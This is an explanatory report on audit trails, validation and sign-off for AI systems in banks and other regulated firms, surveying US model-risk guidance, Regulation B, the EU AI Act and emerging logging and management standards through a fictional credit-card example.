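# Audit trails, assurance and sign-off for AI systems in regulated firms

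## What an assurance layer around an AI system is for

Banks, insurers, hospitals and other regulated firms use software whose behaviour comes partly from training on data, such as a credit-scoring model fitted to past loans or a large language model, which is trained on a large body of writing to produce text. The trained part of a larger system is a *learned component*. An *assurance layer*, or governance wrapper, is the records, checks and approvals that a firm builds around a learned component so that people inside and outside the firm can examine its use.

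The assurance layer should let a risk officer answer three questions about any decision involving the AI system: what happened, from the inputs to the final action; whether the system was fit for this use; and who had authority to use it. Each question needs a separate answer, because a firm can have a complete record of a decision made with an unsuitable model, or use a suitable model without approval from anyone with the authority to give it.

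### A running example: credit-card limits

A fictional bank sets the limits on new credit cards. Applicants send a form with payslips, invoices or bank statements. A language model reads the documents, extracts the applicant's monthly income and debts, and drafts a short memo. A scoring model combines those figures with credit bureau data to estimate the probability that the applicant will default within a year. Fixed rules turn the estimate into a proposed limit, capped at twice the monthly income. A credit officer reads the memo and approves, changes or refuses the limit.

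| Step | What or who carries it out | Where the behaviour comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Read documents, extract figures, draft memo | Language model | Learned: a supplier's training, steered by the bank's written instructions |
| Estimate probability of default | Scoring model | Learned: repayment histories of earlier customers |
| Propose and cap the limit | Rule table | Fixed: bank staff wrote the rules |
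| Approve, change or refuse | Credit officer | Human judgment, within powers the bank has delegated |
| Put the limit on the account | Account software | Fixed: conventional code |

Suppose a freelance designer who earns $4,200 a month asks for a limit of $8,000. The language model, working from a stack of invoices, swaps two digits and extracts an income of $2,400. The estimated default risk still falls in the band that permits $8,000, but the error lowers the cap from $8,400 to $4,800. The officer reads a fluent memo with the wrong income in it and approves $4,800. With the right income, the designer would have received the full $8,000. The fixed rules worked as intended, but some months later the designer complains.

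The language model in this example only returns text and figures. If the bank let it write to applicants for missing documents or set account limits itself, it would be *agentic AI*, which is AI that takes actions through tools, often in many steps.

### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses "assurance" to mean justifying a claim that a system will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so only very rarely. To justify such a claim for conventional software, engineers identify hazards and write requirements, which state what the system must bring about in the world. They derive a specification of the software's behaviour from the requirements, then write code from the specification. Reviewers check that the requirements would prevent the harm, that the specification captures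 the requirements, that the code meets the specification, and that any code that serves no requirement is harmless.

The bank's cap goes through this process easily because its specification is one line of arithmetic. A tester can enter an income of $2,000 and expect a cap of $4,000, and a code reviewer can read the few relevant lines and see that they are correct for every income, including those nobody tested.

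The bank trained the scoring model because it could not write down the right output for each kind of applicant. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a set of training examples takes the place of the written specification, and the set is always incomplete because designers cannot collect data for every combination of inputs. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, had earlier argued that a training set is not an adequate substitute, because it covers only its own members and may not represent the rest of the possibly infinite range of cases that a specification covers.

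Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how many of the usual assurance methods this rules out. They took the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, the main safety standard for automotive electronics and software, weighted each by how strongly the standard recommends it, and asked which would still apply. Without a specification, but with a model whose workings people can read, about half of each type remained. With a specification but an unreadable model, about a quarter of the verification methods and nearly all of the testing methods remained. The figures rest on Salay and Czarnecki's judgment of each method, and they are counts of methods, not measures of lost safety. Still, the same reasoning applies to a bank. If the scoring model is a simple formula, a reviewer can at least inspect how income or past arrears affect the score, but the language model has neither a full specification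 nor workings that people can read.

That leaves testing, but good test results can mislead. The National Academies describe an image classifier that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. They also warn that error rates tend to rise when a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital is used at a hospital with a different mix of patients. The bank could have the same problem if it tested its language model on salaried employees' payslips and then used it on invoices. The problem could also develop gradually if freelancers became a larger share of its applicants. Such change over time in a system's inputs, outputs or accuracy is called *drift*.

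The contrast with older software can be overstated. Mary Shaw, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) that real specifications were never complete either. She retells the case of a computer-controlled chemical reactor that was required to keep all controlled variables unchanged after a fault. The system engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers took the phrase to mean software values such as the setting of the catalyst valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened that valve, and the reactor overheated. Shaw therefore separates correctness, which is whether the code matches its specification, from fitness for purpose, which is whether the system serves the need in its actual setting. On this account, generative AI adds a statistical foundation, so any assurance about its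 results can only be probabilistic.

Shaw's other example is the flawed configuration file that the security company CrowdStrike distributed in July 2024, which disrupted 8.5 million Windows systems and caused estimated damages above $5 billion. The company had validated its code months earlier and treated the new file as mere data. The trained models, the instructions to the language model and the table of risk bands are also data in this sense, and they determine much of how the bank's system behaves. If the bank's change procedures cover only code, staff can alter that behaviour without triggering any check.

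Bloomfield and Rushby respond to this lack of understanding by putting little trust in the learned component and surrounding it with simpler, conventionally engineered guards that catch or contain its failures. They contrast this with trying to build confidence in the component itself by training and examining it carefully, and they accept that many systems need a mix of the two. The bank's cap is one such guard. It failed the designer because it took its income figure from the language model. Bloomfield and Rushby also note that guards often depend on a learned component for information about the world. Comparing the figure with the income on the application form would probably have exposed the error.

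An *assurance case* sets out the whole justification in a form that others can challenge. It has a top claim, subclaims beneath it, evidence for those subclaims, and an argument that connects them. The bank's top claim might be that the language model extracts income accurately enough for use in setting card limits. The support for it would include measured error rates on sample documents and a subclaim that the samples resemble the documents applicants now send. If anyone had written down that subclaim, the lack of freelance invoices in the samples would have been hard to miss.

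### Engineering logs and audit trails

Most software produces logs. Engineers use them to find faults and tune performance, so the logs record things like response times, error codes and training settings. Engineers often delete them after a few weeks. An *audit trail* is a time-ordered record of events and approvals from which somebody can reconstruct a decision, and its readers may include people who do not trust the firm. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a trail that shows what changed, when, and who authorised it. The trail therefore records approvals and waivers as separate events alongside the technical ones, with the name of the person responsible, the reasons and any conditions.

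Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need with an invented bank whose mortgage assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable product. Investigators must find out which version of the model was live in that channel, with which instructions and settings, and who had approved the rollout. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many current deployments this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. They argue from scenarios and do not count how many firms have this problem.

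Two properties separate evidence from ordinary logging. An audit trail should be *tamper-evident*, meaning that later changes can be detected, though not prevented. It should also let a reader retrieve the *decision record*, the entry or linked entries that concern one decision. In the designer's case, that record would include the invoices, the extracted figure of $2,400, the score, the cap, the versions of both models and the officer's approval. Anyone comparing the figure with the invoices would find the mistake within minutes. Explaining the misreading would take further investigation because, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, a trail establishes the sequence of events but not their causes.

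One way to investigate is to *replay* the decision, running it again from its recorded inputs to see whether the output is the same. The rule table will give the same cap every time, but the language model may give a different answer on identical inputs, which is called *output drift*. A correct reading on the second run would therefore not prove that the record of the first run is wrong.

Investigators depend on logs after a failure, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a firm may have to treat logging as a critical function with its own assurance. They cite how hard it was to show conclusively that Horizon, the British Post Office's computer system, had failed.

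### Two kinds of sign-off

The question of authority covers two kinds of sign-off, which firms can easily confuse. *Release sign-off* is a named person's approval to put a new or changed system into use. At the bank, the head of cards might approve the language model for reading applicants' documents, perhaps on condition that it handles only payslips. *Case sign-off* is a named person's approval of a single output before it takes effect, such as the officer's approval of the $4,800 limit.

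Release sign-off and case sign-off rest on different evidence. The person who signs a release looks at test results across many cases and accepts a certain error rate, while the person who signs a case has one file, a few minutes, and usually no idea how often the model is wrong on similar files. Case sign-off can make up for a poor release decision only if the officer detects the errors, and an officer who sees only the memo has little chance of doing so. In the designer's case, the bank would want to know whether the release approval covered invoices. If it did not, the officer acted within their authority but relied on the output of a system that nobody had approved for invoices.

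Authority is also divided between firms. EU law distinguishes the *provider*, which places an AI system on the market or puts it into service, from the *deployer*, which uses it. A bank that buys its language model will depend on the supplier for part of the record. A bank that builds a scoring model for its own use can be both provider and deployer.

### Who checks whom

Banks commonly divide responsibility for risk among three lines of defence. The Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, sets out this arrangement in *Operational risk* (2026), part of its guidelines. The first line is the business unit, which identifies and controls the risks of its own activity. The second is an independent risk function, which forms its own view of those risks, challenges the business and keeps evidence that it did so. The third, normally internal audit, provides independent assurance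 and reviews the work of the other two, including whether validation was really independent. At the example bank, the three lines are the cards business, a model risk team and the internal auditors. The *Statements of Position* of the IIA, the professional body for internal auditors, include a version of this arrangement for organisations in general, refreshed in July 2026.

Four more terms describe what the second line works with. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the US Federal Reserve issued with two other regulators, gives the usual meaning of each in banking.

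- A *model inventory* is the firm's list of models in use or under development, with enough information about each to understand its risks.
- *Materiality* is how much depends on a model's output. It combines exposure, such as the size of the portfolio affected, with the purpose the model serves, and it sets how strictly the firm controls the model.
- *Validation* is the work of checking whether a model performs as expected for its intended use, and where its limits lie. Safety engineers use the word more narrowly, for the question whether they built the right system, and reserve *verification* for whether they built it correctly.
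- *Effective challenge* is critical review by people with the expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to report them, and the standing to get the model changed.

The bank's scoring model is highly material because it affects every card the bank issues. The language model is just as consequential because its income figure enters both the score and the cap, but a busy inventory team might rank it low because it looks like a clerical aid. The bank has to notice this itself, since the Federal Reserve's guidance excludes generative and agentic AI and leaves such tools to firms' own risk management. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, has since given its examiners a framework for AI that covers credit decisions.

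### Kinds of evidence

Whether these arrangements work is partly an empirical question, and different kinds of evidence support different conclusions. Mathematics can establish how much a given number of error-free tests proves, if its assumptions about future cases hold. Laboratory tests can show, under conditions the researchers control, whether replay reproduces an output or whether a model's stated reasons match what drove its answer. Finding out whether an officer would catch a wrong income figure requires experiments on people, most of which lack the workload and stakes of a real credit desk. Field studies examine deployed systems and real audits but seldom have a comparison group. Surveys record what firms report about their own practice. Case reports are the closest to the designer's complaint because they describe what happened to the records after someone disputed a decision. They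 come mostly from disputes that reached a court, a regulator or the press, so they cannot show how often records fail.

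## What laws and supervisors ask firms to record and check

Authorities ask regulated firms for records and checks mainly through laws and regulations, which create duties that courts can enforce, and through supervisory guidance. Guidance describes what a firm's supervisor considers sound practice, and its force depends on how examiners respond when a firm departs from it. If the example bank were American, different texts would apply to different parts of its credit-card decision.

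### The US guidance on models

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The agencies told banks to evaluate each model's conceptual soundness, monitor it in use and compare its outputs with what later happened. They also wanted banks to review every model at least once a year and document it well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked and what its limits were.

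On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance, SR 26-2. The OCC issued the same text to national banks in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew a handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

SR 26-2 defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The agencies exclude simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no such theory behind them. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving. The guidance therefore covers the example bank's scoring model, but not the language model that got the freelance designer's income wrong or the income cap through which that error did harm.

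SR 26-2 still covers the error indirectly. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies treat the quality of a model's inputs as one factor in its risk, and they advise banks to consider how models depend on one another. A validator of the scoring model who followed this advice would ask where the income figures came from.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. They generally let smaller banks rely on internal practices that suit their size, unless a bank has unusually many or complex models or goes beyond traditional community banking.

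Validation has three parts:

- *Conceptual soundness* concerns the design. The validator examines and documents the modelling choices, the assumptions, the selection of data and the tests made during development. Where theory offers little help, the agencies accept measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models.
- *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with real outcomes.
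- *Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or market conditions change.

For the scoring model, outcomes analysis would include checking whether about 3% of customers with an estimated default risk of 3% defaulted. The model predicts default within a year, so the bank has to wait a year for full results and rely on monitoring in the meantime. The analysis would probably still miss the designer's case, because a customer whose limit is too low due to a misread invoice will usually repay, which looks like a success.

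Banks generally validate a model before first using it, but the agencies allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. A bank that uses a model before validating it should pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people concerned about them and choose suitable controls, such as a cap on use or closer monitoring. A bank that extends a model beyond its original purpose should consider further analysis of the new use and review its existing controls. If the bank had applied this advice to its language model, it would have reassessed the model when it moved from payslips to invoices.

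The agencies ask for much less record-keeping. They describe a model inventory as common practice and say that adequate documentation helps a bank keep operating and track recommendations, responses and exceptions. They want it to be clear which individuals are responsible for each main activity, but they do not name an office that must approve a model. The documentation passage sets no retention period and covers models rather than individual decisions, so a bank could follow SR 26-2 closely and still be unable to retrieve the designer's invoices.

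Examiners also cannot enforce the guidance itself. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The OCC's underlying rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, directs examiners to make their criticisms specific to matters that could damage a bank's safety and soundness, harm consumers or lead to violations of law. An examiner could fault the example bank for a weakness that put customers at risk, but not merely for departing from SR 26-2.

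### The OCC's framework for generative and agentic AI

The footnote left banks without specific federal guidance on tools they were already using. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks still had to address the risks. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, proposed testing whether a bank could immediately name the one person accountable for each AI agent running in its critical processes.

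In April the agencies announced they would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. A statement in the ABA Banking Journal (2026) welcomed the plan. The agencies do not appear to have issued the request by early December.

In June, bank regulators were raising AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

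The OCC followed on 4 November with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence", or SI, is the US government's new name for AI, and the OCC takes it from an executive order published in October. It defines the term as the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Some components belong to more than one pillar.

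| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may carry out | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Risk classification and criticality |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Human review or monitoring; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
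| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for its use | Governance and accountability; human review or monitoring; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect, contain and recover from failures | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence there is that the controls keep working | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

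The OCC suggests that banks could tighten controls as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By the same reasoning, the card bank's language model would rank high in risk.

According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may document what a system is and is not for, which data it may access and when a person must review its work. The bank may do this before deployment and after a material change. A line stating that the language model was "not for invoices" would have belonged in that document. The bank may also keep an inventory that links these limits to an owner, and require approval from named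 authorities at important stages of the system's life.

The OCC distinguishes a human *in* the loop, who gives case sign-off as the credit officer does, from a human *on* the loop, who watches the system at work and has the authority and practical means to intervene. The choice may depend on the stakes, the volume of work, the system's autonomy and whether the bank can undo a mistake. Morrison Foerster note that, when monitoring a system, a bank may look beyond average performance to rare events that could cause serious harm. An average error rate can look acceptable even when nearly all of the errors affect freelancers.

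The OCC's framework is for examiners, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework creates no enforceable standard, does not make AI a separate category of risk and does not require banks to define a separate appetite for AI risk. Banks will still want to read it because it shows what an examiner may ask about. The OCC also discloses that it prepared the framework with AI assistance and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

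### Reasons for refusing credit

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Reasons such as "internal policy" or "your score was too low" are not sufficient.

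The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. For a points-based score, it describes one way to identify the reasons. The lender calculates the average points on each factor for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, then reports the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. If the average is 40 points for income and 20 for length of credit history, an applicant with 25 and 18 falls 15 points short on income and 2 on history, so income comes first. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. The lender must give a principal reason even if it would puzzle the applicant, but it need not explain why the factor counted against them.

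Under Regulation B, an offer of less credit than the applicant asked for is not a refusal if the applicant accepts or uses it, so the designer would have had no right to a statement of reasons after starting to use the card. If the designer had turned the offer down, that right would have applied, and the bank might have written "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". That reason would accurately describe what the bank considered, even though it rested on the misread income. The notice could still help, because it would give the designer grounds to ask which income figure the bank used.

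For consumer credit, Regulation B also requires a lender to keep the application, the information it used to evaluate the application and any statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant. This requirement covers much of a decision record, whatever technology the lender used.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, has withdrawn a circular telling lenders that using AI or a complex model did not excuse vague or inaccurate reasons. Lenders must still give specific, accurate reasons because the statute and the regulation require them, but they no longer have an official statement of how this duty applies to models they cannot easily explain. The CFPB's 2026 amendments to Regulation B deal with other matters, namely neutral policies that have unequal effects on protected groups, statements that discourage people from applying, and special-purpose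 lending programmes.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates the AI system directly. Its AI Act classes some uses as high-risk, including assessing individuals' creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance for individuals, and selecting job applicants. The example bank's scoring model would be high-risk under the Act.

It is harder to tell whether the language model counts as high-risk. A provider may treat a system with a listed use as not high-risk if it only performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares an assessment, and does not materially influence the outcome. The exception does not cover systems that profile people. A supplier of document-reading software might well claim the exception, and would have to document its reasoning. The designer's case is a good argument against that claim, because the extracted figure determined the limit.

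Four articles bear directly on records and oversight.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and follow its operation in use. The Act lists specific items to log for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, including the period of each use and the people who verified the result, but it lists none for credit systems. A credit system's log could therefore show that the system ran and raised no alarm without containing the applicant's income. Draft standards on logging are meant to supply some of the missing detail.

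**Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The article governs what the provider makes possible, and experiments are needed to find out whether a busy reviewer then catches errors.

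Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Providers that are financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

**Article 26** places a matching duty on deployers, with the same treatment for financial firms. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A financial firm can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law.

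Because of the special treatment, banks do not need a second archive, but the AI Act alone does not specify how long they must keep their logs. The duty to keep logs covers only those "under their control", so a bank will need a contract that gives it access to any logs its supplier holds.

The provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own system against the Act, without advance approval from a public authority. It signs a declaration of conformity and keeps the technical documentation for ten years after placing the system on the market or putting it into service. A bank that builds a scoring model for its own use would sign the declaration itself. If a credit decision based on the system significantly affects someone, the Act gives them the right to have the deployer clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

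These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 moved the date for most stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

### Britain, Singapore and the Financial Stability Board

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its principles on model risk in Supervisory Statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The five principles apply to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit model risk. A named senior manager takes overall responsibility for the model risk framework.

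SS1/23 defines a model more broadly than SR 26-2. It allows for qualitative output, so it could cover a language model that writes memos. The Authority also asks banks to consider applying parts of the framework to complex fixed rules that have a material effect on business decisions. A British bank could therefore review the document reading, the score and the limit calculation together, whereas SR 26-2 covers only the score.

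The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. Firms would identify where they use AI, keep an inventory and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. The rating would determine how strict the controls should be, including those on data management, testing, human oversight and changes to the system. Such guidelines are not law in Singapore, but the Authority may consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk.

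In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities across countries, published twelve practices for financial firms' use of AI. The Board has no power over firms, so it relies on national authorities to adopt the practices.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | What the firm records | Who approves | Retention | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US) | Model inventory; design, validation, recommendations and exceptions | The bank decides; it should make individual responsibilities clear | No binding period | No, though unsafe practices can bring action |
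| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 (US) | Purpose, permitted use, owner, material changes, incidents | The bank may name authorities for important stages | No binding period | No; it is a guide for examiners |
| Regulation B (US) | Application, information used, stated reasons | Not specified | 25 months after notice for consumer credit | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Automatic event logs; technical documentation | The provider declares conformity; the deployer appoints overseers | Logs at least six months, or with financial services records; technical documentation ten years | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems |
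| SS1/23 (UK) | Model inventory, risk classification, validation results | The bank, with a senior manager responsible for the framework | No binding period | No; it states supervisory expectations |
| Singapore proposal (2025) | AI inventory and risk ratings | The firm, under its board and senior management | No binding period | No, though observance can affect supervision |

The supervisors' guidance mostly covers whether a system is fit for use, while Regulation B and the AI Act's logging articles focus more on establishing what happened. All of these texts let the firm decide who may approve a given system, even where they require that somebody be responsible.

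### Principles or detailed rules

American supervisors have moved away from process and towards broad principles. In a statement in Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould urged examiners to put material financial risks and substantive violations of law ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation.

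The best argument for this approach is that a control's value depends on the firm. The agencies point out in SR 26-2 that a practice that works at one bank may be ineffective at another that uses a similar model for a different purpose. A detailed rule also has to describe a technology that may change before the rule takes effect. The EU settled its logging and oversight duties in 2024, then postponed most of them by sixteen months, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can make progress with the tools they have. A bank that must fill in forms for every model also has fewer skilled people available to find a failing one.

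Critics doubt that principles achieve much when examiners cannot require firms to follow them. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to drop policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks, warning that they could obstruct the oversight that AI risks call for. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance. The agencies' position may still be shifting, since six people familiar with the matter told Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, in October that banking regulators were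 stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks.

The case for detailed rules is strongest for records. A supervisor can judge later whether a bank's validation was good enough, but only if the bank kept the evidence. A log of the invoices a language model read last spring can't be created now. Firms also have reason to keep too little, since they pay for storage and the records may help a customer who sues them. Record-keeping rules can be precise without depending on a particular technology. Regulation B, for example, specifies which information a lender must keep and for how long, and it has applied to both paper files and machine-learned scores. Fitness for use is harder to reduce to a rule because scoring models and document readers need different tests. A fixed minimum for records and broad principles for validation would work better than using either approach for both.

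Neither side can support its case with error rates. The agencies base SR 26-2 on supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, and they don't offer any measure of whether following SR 11-7 led banks to make fewer bad decisions. That would be difficult to measure because large banks came under the same guidance at the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group. Researchers might be able to compare banks just above the $30 billion threshold with banks just below it, but they would need to know how often each bank's models and reviewers were wrong, and none of the regimes requires a bank to publish that.

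## Technical, management and audit standards that assurance can draw on

Most of these rules leave a bank to decide how to log events, organise its controls and show that a system works. Standards provide ready-made methods for these tasks. Committees of companies, public bodies and researchers negotiate the standards, which are usually voluntary unless a law, a supervisor or a contract refers to them.

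The standards relevant to AI support different kinds of assurance. Logging standards cover what a system can record, and management-system standards cover how an organisation runs its AI work. Audit standards govern how an outside accountant reaches a conclusion about something the firm has stated. Assurance-case methods help a firm argue that a particular system is fit for a particular use. If a supplier describes the language model it offers the example bank as "certified", the bank should ask what the certifier examined.

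### Logging standards

Two logging standards are in preparation. ISO and IEC are developing ISO/IEC 24970, and their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, are developing prEN 18229-1. The standards specialist Smith (2026) writes in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international document contains the technical specification, while the European one ties it to the logging duty in the AI Act.

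The basic unit in both is the *event*. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, defines an event as any change of state or circumstances over time, including an expected change that does not happen. For example, an event occurs when the language model extracts an income figure, or when an expected approval from a credit officer never arrives. A log holds only the events that meet criteria set in advance.

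The draft groups events by the purposes that the AI Act sets for logs:

| Class of event | Why the system logs it | Possible example at the card bank |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous situations | To analyse circumstances that expose people to harm, including interference with their fundamental rights | The extracted income is far from the figure on the application form |
| Possible substantial modification | To notice an unplanned change that affects legal compliance or alters the intended purpose | Invoices start to arrive at a model that the provider assessed only for payslips |
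| Post-market monitoring | To let the provider follow performance after release | Officers correct a growing share of income figures |
| The deployer's own monitoring | To let the firm using the system follow its operation | The model returns no figure and staff type one in |

For the purposes of the AI Act, CEN's draft defines *traceability* as the ability to reconstruct from automatic logs how the system was functioning, well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the released version and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet this definition if it showed that a model approved for payslips was reading invoices, even if it omitted the designer's $2,400.

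If a hazardous situation can cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A bank can correct a card limit that it set too low, so this rule might not protect the designer, who complained only after some months.

CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, comes closer to a decision record. A log entry can include a timestamp, the component or person that produced it, a code for the type of event, a severity level and data such as the model's input and output. An entry can be triggered during ordinary operation, for example by a software error, an unusual input or a user's request, when automated monitoring detects drift or an input outside the system's intended domain, or when a human overseer intervenes. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering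 association, adds that entries about errors cover the failed operation, any retries or fallback, and the recovery.

The draft leaves open choices that determine whether any of this would have helped the designer. Risk determines which events a system detects, treats as relevant and logs. Swapping two digits causes no software error, and $2,400 is an unremarkable income, so a log of faults and outliers would have contained nothing about the mistake. A detector for unfamiliar inputs might have flagged the invoices. The bank could be sure of having the figure only if someone had decided to fully log every extraction used in a credit decision.

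The stated reasons for this flexibility are that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that logging adds cost and can slow the system down. Those reasons are weaker for credit decisions, where each application produces a few pages of text and several numbers. The draft puts some pressure on a provider that logs less, because the technical documentation must explain and justify the criteria. Organisations are also expected to identify how they will protect the integrity of logs, and a hash chain is one way to do so.

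Neither document is yet a settled basis for compliance. National bodies voted on the ISO/IEC 24970 draft until February 2026, and Smith reports that it reached the final-draft stage that spring. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, already labels the international text ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the European version as a final draft. CEN sent prEN 18229-1 to its national members for comment on 28 May 2026, and the Serbian standards institute, ISS (2026), lists 27 July as the end of that stage. CEN plans to publish it on 30 May 2027, only six months before the AI Act's duties start for most stand-alone high-risk systems.

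### Management systems

A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to direct part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for management systems that cover AI. CEN's *Information technology*, which contains the international text, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess and treat AI risks, assess how its systems affect people, control its documents, run internal audits and correct failures. An annex lists reference controls, including one on event logs. The organisation decides which controls it needs and justifies leaving out the others.

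The standard applies to firms that use AI as well as those that supply it, so both the bank and its language-model supplier could seek certification. Certificates come from independent certification bodies rather than ISO. These bodies audit the organisation, usually return every year and repeat the full audit after three years. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific rules for them, including what their auditors must know and how to work out the time an audit needs. Without such rules, a certifier could send an auditor who was experienced in checking document registers but had never examined a test of a trained model.

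An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives a supplier no special standing under the EU AI Act. According to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the European Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the final text of the Act. The European standards bodies therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for the quality-management system that the Act requires of providers. They have since adopted the ISO text as well, which ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026) lists as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, so a supplier that follows it can truthfully claim to follow a European standard on AI management.

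EN 18286 does give that standing. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the European Commission's research service (JRC), explains that a provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as the first standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, reports that it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and listed in the Official Journal on 14 October. If the logging standard also took three months from adoption to listing, providers that follow it would have the presumption only from about the end of August 2027.

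CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of EN 18286, *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, counts customers' expectations as part of quality. The draft's clauses cover data management, verification and validation, suppliers, changes to AI systems and the reporting of serious incidents. The example bank would need a quality management system of this kind as the provider of its own scoring model. A low limit would disappoint the designer, but under the draft's definition it would be a quality problem only if it involved a breach of a regulatory requirement.

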